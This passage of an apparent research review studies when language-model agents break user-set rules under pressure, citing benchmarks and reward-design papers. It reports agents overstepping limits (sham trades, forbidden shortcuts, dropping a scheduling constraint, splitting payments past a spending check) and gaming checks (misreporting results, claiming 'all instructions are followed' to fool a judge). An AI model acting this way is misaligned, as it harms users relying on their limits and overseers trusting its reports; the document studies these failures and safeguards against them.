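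Each job comes in two versions with the same files, tools and rules. One version requires the result, usually with the words "we must ensure", while the other presents it as desirable or as a way to get a reward. Four language models score each run, except that no model scores its own runs. A run counts as a violation if the median score indicates intentional misconduct.

| Model | Violations, target rewarded | Violations, target demanded |
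|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

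The average violation rate was about 29% when the prompt rewarded reaching the target and 33% when it demanded it. In 83% of the matched pairs, the model either kept the rule in both versions or broke it in both. Of the other 80 pairs, the model broke the rule only under the demand in 50 and only under the reward in 30.

The comparison isolates the effect of the request's wording, which made little difference on average, but not the effect of what the agent stands to gain. In a hospital job, both versions say that a safety score of 98 avoids an external audit, so the gain is the same. In a job about a journal submission, passing a statistical check means "a good chance of acceptance" in one version and is a condition of acceptance in the other, so the wording of the request and the stakes change together. The comparison also lacks a version without a target, which would show how often agents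 break these rules when they have nothing to gain.

The type of job mattered far more than the wording. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing the journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal that involved nearly the same steps. If models gave honesty a fixed weight, they would have to give much more weight to publication than to funding to produce this gap. It seems more likely that a grant application leads models to account for the consequences of false numbers.

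Li and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own runs afterward. Of the 11 models that committed violations, seven called at least 82% of their own violations unethical, which suggests that they understood the rules. But the researchers explained in the judging prompt what counts as misconduct, so a model may have recognized a problem it hadn't considered while working.

Claude Opus 4.7 kept the rules in all 80 of its runs, which shows that a capable agent can work under these targets without breaking them. Because the runs covered only 40 jobs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9% of such jobs.

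### A target that no model had reached

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which language models run six firms. Eight models took turns running one of the two roasting firms, with instructions to maximize its net income over 90 days. The researchers observed no misconduct, and none of the eight even contacted the rival roaster.

They then gave both roasters a target for a 30-day run, either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income. Each was higher than any model had reached in that time without a target. The prompt threatened the agent with replacement if it missed the target and told it that it could decide how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and one of four models ran the other. The table shows in how many runs the two roasters inflated their results through sham trades with each other.

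| Model running the rival firm | Revenue target | Income target, sham profits count | Income target, most sham profits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, although it faced the same target and the same threat.

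The last two columns differ almost only in how much an agent gains from a sham trade. The target and the threat are the same in both, but in one, an accounting correction at the end of the run removes most of the profit from such a trade. With the correction, the number of runs with sham trades fell from 6 of 12 to 1 of 12, so the agents evidently responded to the size of the gain. They hadn't necessarily become more honest, because the two GPT-6 Astra agents looked for other ways to raise the reported figure.

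However, the prompt with the target didn't prohibit sham trades. Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence to the revenue prompt, either a warning about an audit or a statement that such trades are fraud and not permitted. With GPT-6 Astra running both firms, each sentence eliminated the trades in all three runs. Average revenue fell from about $34,500 to about $17,300, below the target. The audit warning lowers the expected value of misconduct by making it riskier, but the prohibition leaves the reward for meeting the target unchanged, and the agents still gave up that reward once the prompt stated a rule against the trades. Three runs are very few, but this result is some evidence against collapse.

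### Long tasks and orders to finish

An agent can also come under pressure without a target to meet. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) extended trip-planning tasks from TravelPlanner from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, and in another variant made the tools unreliable. Both changes lowered compliance, and it fell more for explicit user requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones.

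The agent had nothing to gain by exceeding the budget in these longer tasks, so the overruns look more like neglect than a deliberate trade for a better result. A model can often meet common-sense requirements from general knowledge, but it has to keep track of this user's budget for 50 steps.

Jiang and Tang then added strict rules to several kinds of task and compared low pressure with high pressure. The high-pressure condition included urgent requests and goals that conflicted with the rules.

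| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

They conclude that agents sacrifice rules to achieve their goals. GPT-4o fits this, but three of the five models achieved fewer goals under high pressure, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose compliance dropped most. Breaking a rule to achieve a goal should make success more likely, so these three may simply have coped badly with harder tasks. The goal score is also hard to interpret because a justified refusal counts as success when a task is impossible within the rules. All five models are now old.

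One of their examples is more convincing. A traveler has to reach Tokyo by 9:00, a rule prohibits flying, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent decided to book a flight when the request stressed urgency, but refused in the same situation when the request didn't.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related kind of pressure with better controls. In each of its 97 office scenarios, the agent can't complete the request without breaking a rule, so it should do what it can, stop and report. In a control version without the rule, it should finish the job. The rule appears either in the user's request or in an internal document that the request refers to. In the persistent condition, the agent has instructions not to leave the task unfinished, and the software sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early.

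| Where the rule appears | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages over 12 open models, which fell into two groups. Six broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs without persistence and 72% to 90% with it. The other six broke them in at most 6.2% of runs without persistence and 14.4% with it. In 388 runs, GLM 5.3 never broke a rule stated by the user. It took the same action in 94.3% of the control tasks, where no rule prohibited it, so it wasn't just reluctant to act.

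Forgetting explains few of the violations of document rules. With persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool in 98.3% of violations, and the agent had written the rule down in 89% of a judged sample. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for breaking rules. They may therefore be trading compliance for progress on the goal, but the judge also classified 37 of 178 violations as tests or mistakes, and a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

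Lee and colleagues also checked whether the extra turns caused the increase. When the software sent only an automatic marker, without an instruction to continue, violations changed significantly in only one of 24 combinations of model and rule location. The instruction therefore seems to be responsible, rather than the extra turns. But finishing was worth no more in the persistent condition than in the other condition, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents gain more by finishing.

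### What else changes under pressure

A prompt that adds pressure is usually longer and more emphatic, and it can change what the model thinks the user wants. If a manager writes "we must invite 50 patients" and only 30 meet the rule, a model may conclude that the manager has relaxed the rule, and follow what it takes to be a newer, higher-ranked instruction. Unfinished-Bench has the same problem because the user's message says not to leave the task unfinished. Pressure can also make agents careless. In EAIR, they checked earlier payments less often under strong pressure.

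Obedience to the user can't explain every violation. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models an investment task with a cap on how much they could put into a risky asset. When the user explicitly asked them to exceed the cap, none did. When they had a target for returns and no such request, two models exceeded the cap in more than 90% of decisions and two others in more than 30%. An explicit request to break a rule may make a model more cautious than a target does.

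An offer of personal gain can also raise suspicion. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) compares messages sent to agents making audit judgments, using a filler message to control for length and form. Compared with the filler, adding a career inducement made agents yield less in all 12 settings and describe the message as a threat more often. The inducement also praised the agent, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the offer.

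Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, separate the possible causes better by changing one factor at a time. Each of their seven computer tasks has a permitted route and a shortcut, and the shortcut is forbidden in the three conditions below. Ten models tried every task three times in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
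|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes, permitted route open | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |
| Critical stakes, permitted route open | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |
| Ordinary stakes, permitted route blocked | 37 of 210 (17.6%) |

Describing the task as critical did not change how often agents took the shortcut, but blocking the permitted route made them take it more often. An agent gains much more from the shortcut when that route is blocked, because the shortcut may then be the only way to finish, whereas otherwise it saves some effort at most. The increase supports the idea that agents break limits more often when they gain more by it, although a blocked agent has also had attempts fail, which may suggest to it that a workaround is acceptable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut, even in 21 runs each with the permitted route blocked.

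The result for critical stakes is hard to interpret because the stakes described in a prompt may not motivate models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models did no better work when a prompt offered outcomes they had ranked highly, even saving 1,000 lives. Raising stakes that don't motivate a model can't show whether it would break a rule to get something it does pursue.

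### Raising the gain in steps

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and raised the agents' target after periods 10 and 20. A matched group with the same rule and number of periods kept the original target and never broke the rule. The table shows the average violation rate of the eight models whose target rose.

| Task and rule | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
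| Investing, with a cap on one holding | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Setting wages, with a legal minimum | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |

The matched group rules out length as the cause. Violations began only when agents could no longer meet the target within the rule. In the wage task, for example, the final target was 2,200 yuan and the legal minimum was 2,320. An agent that weighs the rule against the target in a single score could show this jump, because breaking the rule gains it much more once it can't reach the target legally. But an agent that treated both as hard limits would face a contradiction at the same point and might drop the rule. Raising the investment target again didn't increase violations, though most models were already near the maximum violation rate.

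Three of the eight models never paid less than the minimum wage. Two of those three, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, broke the investment cap in at least 90% of decisions after the target first rose, so an agent's compliance with one rule doesn't reliably predict its compliance with another.

The clearest evidence of graded trading comes from Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They paired 14 goals with 18 harmful actions and told Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that it had to either carry out the harm or lose the goal. In separate questions, the model compared the goals with one another and the harms with one another, which gave each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. Jaipersaud and Creager then measured how strongly the model leaned toward the harmful answer and fitted the formula

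lean toward harm = *a* + *b* × importance of the goal − *c* × severity of the harm

The formula explained about 56% of the variation among pairs that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Goal importance alone explained 23% and harm severity alone 30%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised the figure only to 59%, so a more important goal pushed the model toward harm by a similar amount whatever the harm was, as it would in a weighted score. If avoiding harm had strict priority, the goal's importance shouldn't matter.

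The test used short prompts in the same format throughout, so length and emphasis are unlikely to explain the pattern. But it covered only one older model, forced a choice between two answers, and dealt with harm in general rather than a limit set by a user. When the same model had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. It mostly failed to resolve the conflict, so the low rate doesn't show that it put avoiding harm first.

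### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would keep the prompt the same and vary the gain from breaking the limit in the agent's environment. Suppose a user asks an agent to order ten laptops at the lowest price and adds, "Only buy from suppliers with a signed contract, whatever the saving." A supplier without a contract always charges $8,000. The only supplier with a contract charges $8,100, $8,800, $10,000, $12,000 or $16,000, depending on the run.

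The prompt and the forbidden purchase stay the same each time, but the saving grows from $100 to $8,000. No offer looks suspiciously cheap, and the agent can always finish the job without breaking the rule. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) uses a similar grid to test how much money models will accept on a user's behalf in exchange for inconveniences such as waiting, but it gives them no rule to break.

The tester should also run the task at every price without the contract rule. If the agent doesn't buy the cheaper laptops even without the rule, it isn't responding to the saving, and a low violation rate with the rule would mean little. In half of the runs with the rule, the tester should repeat the rule just before the purchase to check for forgetting.

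| Violations as the saving grows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stay near zero | The agent follows the rule at these prices |
| Stay level, well above zero | It forgets or misreads the rule |
| Rise, but not when the tester repeats the rule | Larger savings distract it from the rule |
| Rise even when the tester repeats the rule | It trades the rule against the saving |

With 200 runs at each price, an agent that commits no violations at a given price probably has a true violation rate below about 1.5%. This sample is large enough to detect a fairly small increase.

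A second round could add a spending demand while the contract supplier charges $10,000 or more. In some runs the user writes "You must spend less than $9,000", and in others the user also writes that the contract rule still comes first. If violations appear with the demand and disappear with the added sentence, the agent probably took the demand as permission to break the rule. If they continue despite the added sentence and become more common as the saving grows, the agent is breaking the rule to save money, even though the user explicitly put the rule first.

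## Why structure is lost and what preserves it

An agent that breaks a purchasing rule more often as the saving grows is weighing the rule against the money. One explanation is that training merges many criteria into one reward, so the model learns trade-offs between them, such as how much courtesy makes up for a factual error. It would then apply those trade-offs even when a user states a strict order of priority.

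### The argument from a single reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rank a model's replies. A second model learns to predict the rankings by giving each reply a number, called a reward, and training then adjusts the first model to produce replies with higher rewards. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety have to share a scale because the training algorithm can follow only one number. In Sarma's example, accuracy adds 100 points to the reward, and the system will give up accuracy whenever doing so gains 101 points of user satisfaction.

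Sarma concludes that such systems can't treat any norm as binding. To do so, a system would have to exclude some boundaries from all tradeoffs and stop at a boundary even when continuing has the highest expected value. In Sarma's view, an optimizer does neither, because it treats a forbidden action as a low-scoring one and chooses whatever scores higher.

Sarma also rejects the usual solutions. Training a model to refuse only adds a large penalty, which a cleverly worded prompt can outweigh. A filter outside the model manages the optimizer without changing it. A priority order also fails, because someone has to decide how much of the first objective is enough before moving to the second, and that decision reveals the point at which the first can be traded away.

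This last step seems wrong. The Lisbon user's 8.0 is where a higher rating stops counting. No saving makes up for a rating below it, and the user loses nothing they asked for by paying less for any rating above it. The threshold doesn't set a rate of exchange, which would be the number of dollars that offset a tenth of a point. A single number doesn't have to imply trading either, since large enough finite weights can reproduce a strict order. The argument therefore depends on which number developers use and what the model learns from it.

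### How developers combine criteria

Many developers train models with a reward that averages over constraints. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), the reward is the mean score over all of a request's constraints. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses the fraction of required criteria that a reply meets, on about 900 training tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. With 20 criteria, exceeding the user's budget would lower the reward by 5 percentage points, the same as any other missed criterion.

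Other rewards include a veto. The one in *CARE* (2026) is

reward = quality score × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

where each *s* is 1 if the reply respects a certain constraint and 0 if it doesn't. One violation makes the whole reward zero. The constraints in *CARE* are there to stop models from gaming the scoring, but a developer could use the same formula for a budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a looser version, introduced because a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". The reward falls to zero if a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so a single partial miss doesn't trigger the veto.

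Suppose a developer trains a booking agent on the late-flight version of the Lisbon request, using a checklist of four items: the $600 cap, the airport location, free cancellation and a rating of at least 8.0.

| Booking | Average | All-or-nothing | Average, with vetoes for cap and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, over the cap | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| C, no free cancellation | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
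| D, in the center | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| E, rated 7.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| F, $40 more than A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average penalizes breaking the cap no more than falling 0.2 points short on rating. Vetoes separate the limits from the preferences, but they leave C and E tied even though the user ranked cancellation above rating. None of the three rewards scores A above F. The developer would have to add unequal weights and a small term for price.

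Averages are popular partly because models learn from them more easily. In one common training method, the model writes several replies to the same request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's mean. Suppose a weak model writes eight replies per request, and only 2% of its replies meet every requirement. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight score zero about 85% of the time, which leaves nothing to reinforce. With an average, a reply that meets six requirements still scores higher than one that meets four.

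The drawback of averaging, according to *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), is that two replies can earn the same score by meeting completely different requirements. Its method trains another model to predict which words in a reply matter for each requirement. If the user asked for no formulas, training can then penalize the formula without penalizing the good sentences around it. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) gets more out of a strict reward by taking a reply that missed some requirements, deleting those requirements from the instruction, and counting the reply as a success for the shorter instruction.

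*AdvancedIF* (2025) directly compares the two kinds of reward. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick with each, and with an equal mix of both, then measured how often each version met every criterion in a request.

| Training reward | Complex single requests | Requirements from earlier turns | Developer instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
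| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Equal mix | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

The paper prints 55.7 as the average for the mix, but its three scores average 52.8.

The fractional reward made the model worse at complex single requests than it had been before training. This fits the argument, because credit for each item weakens the incentive to complete the set. But the same reward produced the best score on requirements from earlier turns, which doesn't follow from the argument. The test also counts only complete successes, so it favors a model trained on the same standard. The researchers suspect that noisy judging also hurt the fractional reward. They call the comparison preliminary, and it doesn't measure whether either model improved on one criterion at the expense of another.

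A strict reward also depends on an accurate judge. Early in this project, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, and the judge gave it credit for them. The researchers had to add a criterion against such claims.

### From a reward to a rate of exchange

A reward can be a single number and still weigh criteria differently for each request. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that takes a principle written in ordinary language and scores replies by it. The principle can combine several criteria and set their order of priority, so the same two replies can earn different rewards under different principles. A model trained with these rewards could learn to follow whichever order the user states. The 200 principles Yu and colleagues wrote concern qualities of text such as tone and structure, so it is still unclear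 how useful the method is for budgets and bookings.

There is reasonable evidence that models have something like default rates of exchange. Kireyev could estimate what most of the tested models would pay for a better-rated hotel, and in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, a simple sum of goal importance and harm severity explained much of what one older model did. Neither result shows where the rates came from. They could predate reward training, because models first learn from human writing, in which people often discuss whether a nicer room is worth the money. A tester could check by giving the same model PriceBench's hotel choices before and after reward training, since prices that barely change would mean the reward didn't create them.

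### A model need not calculate what its training rewarded

When a user asks an ordinary agent for a hotel in Lisbon, no reward model scores the options. The trained model generates words from learned probabilities. It may have learned to estimate a reward internally or to follow a simpler rule, such as rejecting every hotel above the price cap.

Sarma accepts a similar distinction for people. Natural selection favored reproductive success, but it produced minds that make decisions without calculating reproductive success each time. People can therefore stop at a boundary even though an optimizing process shaped them. Sarma denies that this applies to language models, on the grounds that maximizing an objective determines everything they do. But training shapes a model before anyone uses it, much as selection shaped people before they made any decisions. By the same reasoning, a model could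 follow rules too, unless further evidence shows that models calculate something like a reward as they act.

Sarma could reply that good behavior doesn't prove that a norm governs it. A courtroom recording and a witness can both show accurately where the defendant was, but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth. This distinction may matter for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. But Sarma also predicts that agents will cross any boundary under enough pressure, and the results so far are mixed. Several models broke investment caps once they could no longer meet their targets legally, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a forbidden shortcut, even with the permitted route blocked. Sarma could attribute that compliance to too little pressure, but users mainly need to know whether the agent will stay within the limit under the pressures it will actually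 meet.

A fixed rate of exchange between wishes and cost also explains the clearest cases of collapse poorly, because Gemini 3.7 Flash didn't treat cost consistently. It traded wishes against cost when it used ASTOR's grammar, but mostly ignored cost when it wrote solver code.

A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with an averaged reward and one with vetoes for hard limits. Both copies would then handle the laptop purchase, with the saving from breaking the contract rule varied from $100 to $8,000. If the argument is right, violations should rise with the saving in the first copy and stay flat in the second. If they rise equally in both, something other than the averaging is probably causing them.

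### What a successful remedy reveals about the cause

Many failures have simpler explanations than a learned trade-off between saving money and following rules. A request may contain too many requirements, the agent may search too little, or the user's wording may be unclear. Fixing only one of these causes can show how much it contributed. For example, running code helped agents in COMPASS find cheaper trips, and spelling out the required response helped GPT-6 Astra recognize when it needed to ask. Neither change alters how much weight a model gives to money or to a broken rule, so a learned trade-off probably did not cause the failures that disappeared.

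Other remedies work regardless of the cause, so their success reveals little about it. A card with a $600 limit will stop the agent from booking B whether it lost track of the cap, added the costs incorrectly or exceeded the cap by $15 to get a 9.4 rating. The results of retraining are also hard to interpret, because retraining can improve both a model's attention to instructions and its priorities.

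### Training a model to put one goal first

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, train a model to put harmlessness or honesty before helpfulness. They call the method Self-Priority Alignment, or Self-Priority Optimization in the paper's title. It needs no human labels, because the model scores its own replies:

1. The model writes several different replies to each question and scores each one on both goals.
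2. It reads all of these replies and their scores, writes an improved reply and scores that too.
3. The method discards the set unless the improved reply beats every earlier one on both goals. It also discards sets whose scores vary too much or too little.
4. It forms pairs of replies. The preferred reply is the one with the higher score on the first goal or, if they tie, on the second.
5. Training makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely than the other.

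The fourth step is a lexicographic comparison, but the fifth brings a sum back in. Each pair counts for more when the replies' total scores are further apart:

weight = (difference between the two totals ÷ average difference)^*α*

Here *α* is a positive number that the developer chooses. The strict order determines which reply in a pair is preferred, but the pair's weight depends on the difference between the replies' total scores, with both goals counted equally. Suppose one reply scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 and 4. The strict order prefers the first, but both total 12, so the pair has a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it. The third step further reduces what the model learns about priority, because the improved reply beats the others on both goals, so pairs that include it involve no conflict between the goals.

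The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training. The first goal is honesty on HoneSet and harmlessness on the other sets.

| Training questions | Test questions | First goal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | SafeRLHF | 9.62 → 9.90 | 5.23 → 7.14 |
| HoneSet | HoneSet | 6.30 → 7.75 | 7.75 → 7.83 |
| SafeRLHF | JailbreakTrigger | 9.07 → 9.80 | 4.99 → 6.35 |
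| SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 8.22 → 9.29 | 6.11 → 5.26 |

In the last row the model became more harmless and less helpful, which a strict order permits. But the loss wasn't necessary, because a variant trained on the same pairs with a more standard formula did better on both, scoring 9.57 for harmlessness and 6.25 for helpfulness on the same questions.

Huang and colleagues also compared their method with Reward Soups, which uses weights. With harmlessness weighted nine to one, Reward Soups matched their method's harmlessness score of 9.90 on SafeRLHF but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness. As the weight on harmlessness was lowered, the harmlessness score fell to 9.30 at eight to two, then rose to 9.80 at seven to three and 9.87 at six to four. A higher weight didn't reliably produce a higher score, which is a practical reason to prefer an explicit order. But Reward Soups protected harmlessness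 just as well at nine to one, so these results don't show that only a strict order can protect the top goal.

This kind of training fixes one order of priorities in advance. It can teach a model to put harmlessness first for everyone, but the Lisbon user wants cancellation before rating, and the next user may want the reverse. To follow both users, a model would need training on many stated orders, including pairs of requests that differ only in their order.

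### Keeping one score above a threshold

A developer can also steer a model while it writes, without retraining it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which applies Simon's idea of satisficing by maximizing one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above chosen thresholds. To check whether a threshold made sense, the researchers first had GPT-4 judge replies scored on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0. It judged more than 90% of replies scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so pushing scores much higher seemed to offer little benefit.

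Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates the final rewards that each would lead to, using sample continuations of the reply. It then calculates a weight for each threshold and chooses the next token with

probability ∝ original probability × exp[(*Q*₁ + *λ*₂*Q*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*Q*ₙ) ÷ *β*]

*Q*₁ is the estimated reward to maximize, and the other *Q*s are the estimated rewards with thresholds. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to its original behavior. Each *λ* is the weight for one threshold, and it is zero when the reply would meet that threshold without it.

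Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first and *β* is 1. The first leads to a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −15, and the second to 1 and −9. With no weight on harmlessness, the model would choose the first token 73% of the time, for an average harmlessness of about −13.4. This is below the threshold of −12, so the weight has to rise. At a weight of 1/6, both tokens have the same combined score, the model chooses each half the time, and the average harmlessness is exactly −12.

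SITAlign therefore uses a weighted score to enforce a threshold, which is another reason not to treat a score as proof of collapse. The example also shows that the guarantee holds only on average, since the model still picks the token that leads to −15 half the time. That may be acceptable for tone or humor but, as with the method of Dima and colleagues, not for a budget. Even the average may miss the threshold, because SITAlign approximates the weights to avoid a slow exact calculation at every token.

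In tests with small models, GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of a baseline. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that combines the rewards with weights. The weighted method scored higher on harmlessness, as one would expect if SITAlign stops trading helpfulness for harmlessness once harmlessness reaches its threshold. Raising the threshold made SITAlign's replies less helpful.

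The thresholds apply only while the model writes, so each user could have different ones. But someone still needs a reward model that measures the relevant quality, and must work out which of its scores matches what the user considers good enough.

### A school without a start time

For limits that a program can calculate, using a solver is more dependable than changing the model's probabilities. The agent still has to describe the problem to the solver, and it may change a limit in the process. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studies this with a simplified version of a real scheduling problem in San Francisco. The only hard limit is that each of ten schools gets exactly one start time, either 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The agent also tries to spread students across the three times, which saves on buses, and to keep the schedule close to the current one.

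Language models played 436 parents, principals and other stakeholders, each with private preferences. Two of the agents, both running GPT-4.1, had similar instructions and received solutions as readable schedules. One could rewrite the optimization model's code. The other could use only four tools, which let it:

- require or forbid a start time for a school
- change the balance between spreading students out and avoiding disruption
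- set a maximum for either measure
- remove a constraint to undo an earlier change

In one conversation, the principal of Everett Middle School asked the first agent for a later start and a more even spread of students. The agent moved Everett to 9:30 and then suggested letting some schools go without a start time, to show how tight the schedule was. The principal agreed, and the agent rewrote the code so that the solver could return a valid schedule with no start time for McCoppin, a preschool.

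The agent with fixed tools couldn't make that change. When the same simulated principal wanted Everett at 9:30 with less disruption across the district, the agent found no schedule with an average change below 16 minutes. It reported this and offered to relax the target or try an earlier time for Everett.

The tool-based agent found a best possible schedule for 65.1% of the stakeholders, compared with 54.8% for the agent that edited code. Drossman and colleagues describe errors like McCoppin's as a consistent pattern with code-editing agents but don't count them. McCoppin's error looks more like bad modeling than a learned trade-off, since the agent presented the missing start time as an experiment and asked first. The principal's consent was a weak safeguard, because someone without modeling experience can't easily tell that the change removes a basic requirement.

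Fixed tools also distort some requests. The agent can require or forbid a start time for a particular school, but it can't record that a parent would slightly prefer 8:40. It either ignores the preference or turns it into a hard limit, which may rule out a schedule the parent would have liked better overall. The tools also can't be used to check whether the agent has understood the parent, and even the better agent missed the best schedule for more than a third of the stakeholders.

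*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) tries to catch misunderstandings before modeling begins. An interviewing agent asks at most one question per turn until it has the goal, the decisions to make and the constraints, then shows the user a summary to correct. Xie warns that starting with an incomplete description yields models that are "technically correct but practically wrong". With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full system reached 75% accuracy on IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems. The solver can't correct a misstated constraint, so if a $600 budget were entered as $6,000, it would enforce the $6,000 limit.

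ORPilot also sends the model back to rewrite its code when the solver finds no solution. This helps if the code contains a mistake, but if the user's limits conflict, it could encourage the model to drop one of them. The software should first check whether the code matches the summary the user approved. If it does, the agent should report the conflict to the user.

### Checks just before the agent acts

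A check outside the model can stop a forbidden action even when other safeguards have failed. Suppose the Lisbon agent pays through software that refuses any charge that would take the trip's total above $600. If the agent chooses hotel B for its 9.4 rating, the payment for $615 won't go through.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how to combine several such checks. Each one gives a proposed action a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0 means that the check would hold the action. If every check has a veto, the action goes ahead only when none of them scores zero. A weighted sum instead lets the action through when

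*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ ≥ *τ*

where the *w*s are weights, the *s*s are scores and *τ* is the passing mark.

Imagine four checks with weights of 0.25 each, covering the total, the seller, the dates and the user's approval. With a passing mark of 0.7, a booking that is over budget but perfect otherwise scores 0.75 and goes through. A weighted sum preserves a check's veto only if perfect scores on all the others aren't enough to pass. When the weights add up to 1, this means

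*τ* > 1 − *w*

for that check. Here, any mark above 0.75 gives all four checks a veto. If the smallest weight were 0.1, the mark would have to be above 0.9, and the software would then hold an action that scored 0.85 on every check even though none of them objected. The paper recommends keeping weighted sums for choosing among options that have already passed, which is the same division of labor as filtering first and ranking afterward.

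In the Lisbon request, a payment limit blocks only B of the five wrong bookings. To block D, the software would also need the landing time, the hotel's location and the rule that connects them. C, E and F break no hard limit, so the software could reject them only by comparing them with A, which is the agent's job. The limit also applies only to payments that pass through the software. If the hotel collects the $24 tourist tax at the front desk, the software will approve F at $580 and the user will pay $604.

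The agent may also look for a way around a refusal, as some agents in *Instrumental Choices* did when the permitted route was blocked. If the software checked each charge separately instead of the trip's total, the agent could split the payment for B into one charge for one night and another for two.

Strict enforcement can also block a booking that the user would have wanted. If a hotel charges $540 for the room and places a temporary $100 hold on the card, a simple limit blocks the booking because the total is $640, even though the user will get the $100 back. It would also block a $605 room that the user would gladly take. In both cases, the software can pause the payment and ask the user to approve that amount for that hotel. The approval shouldn't raise the limit for anything else, and if the user doesn't answer, the payment should stay paused unless they have said in advance what the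 agent may do.
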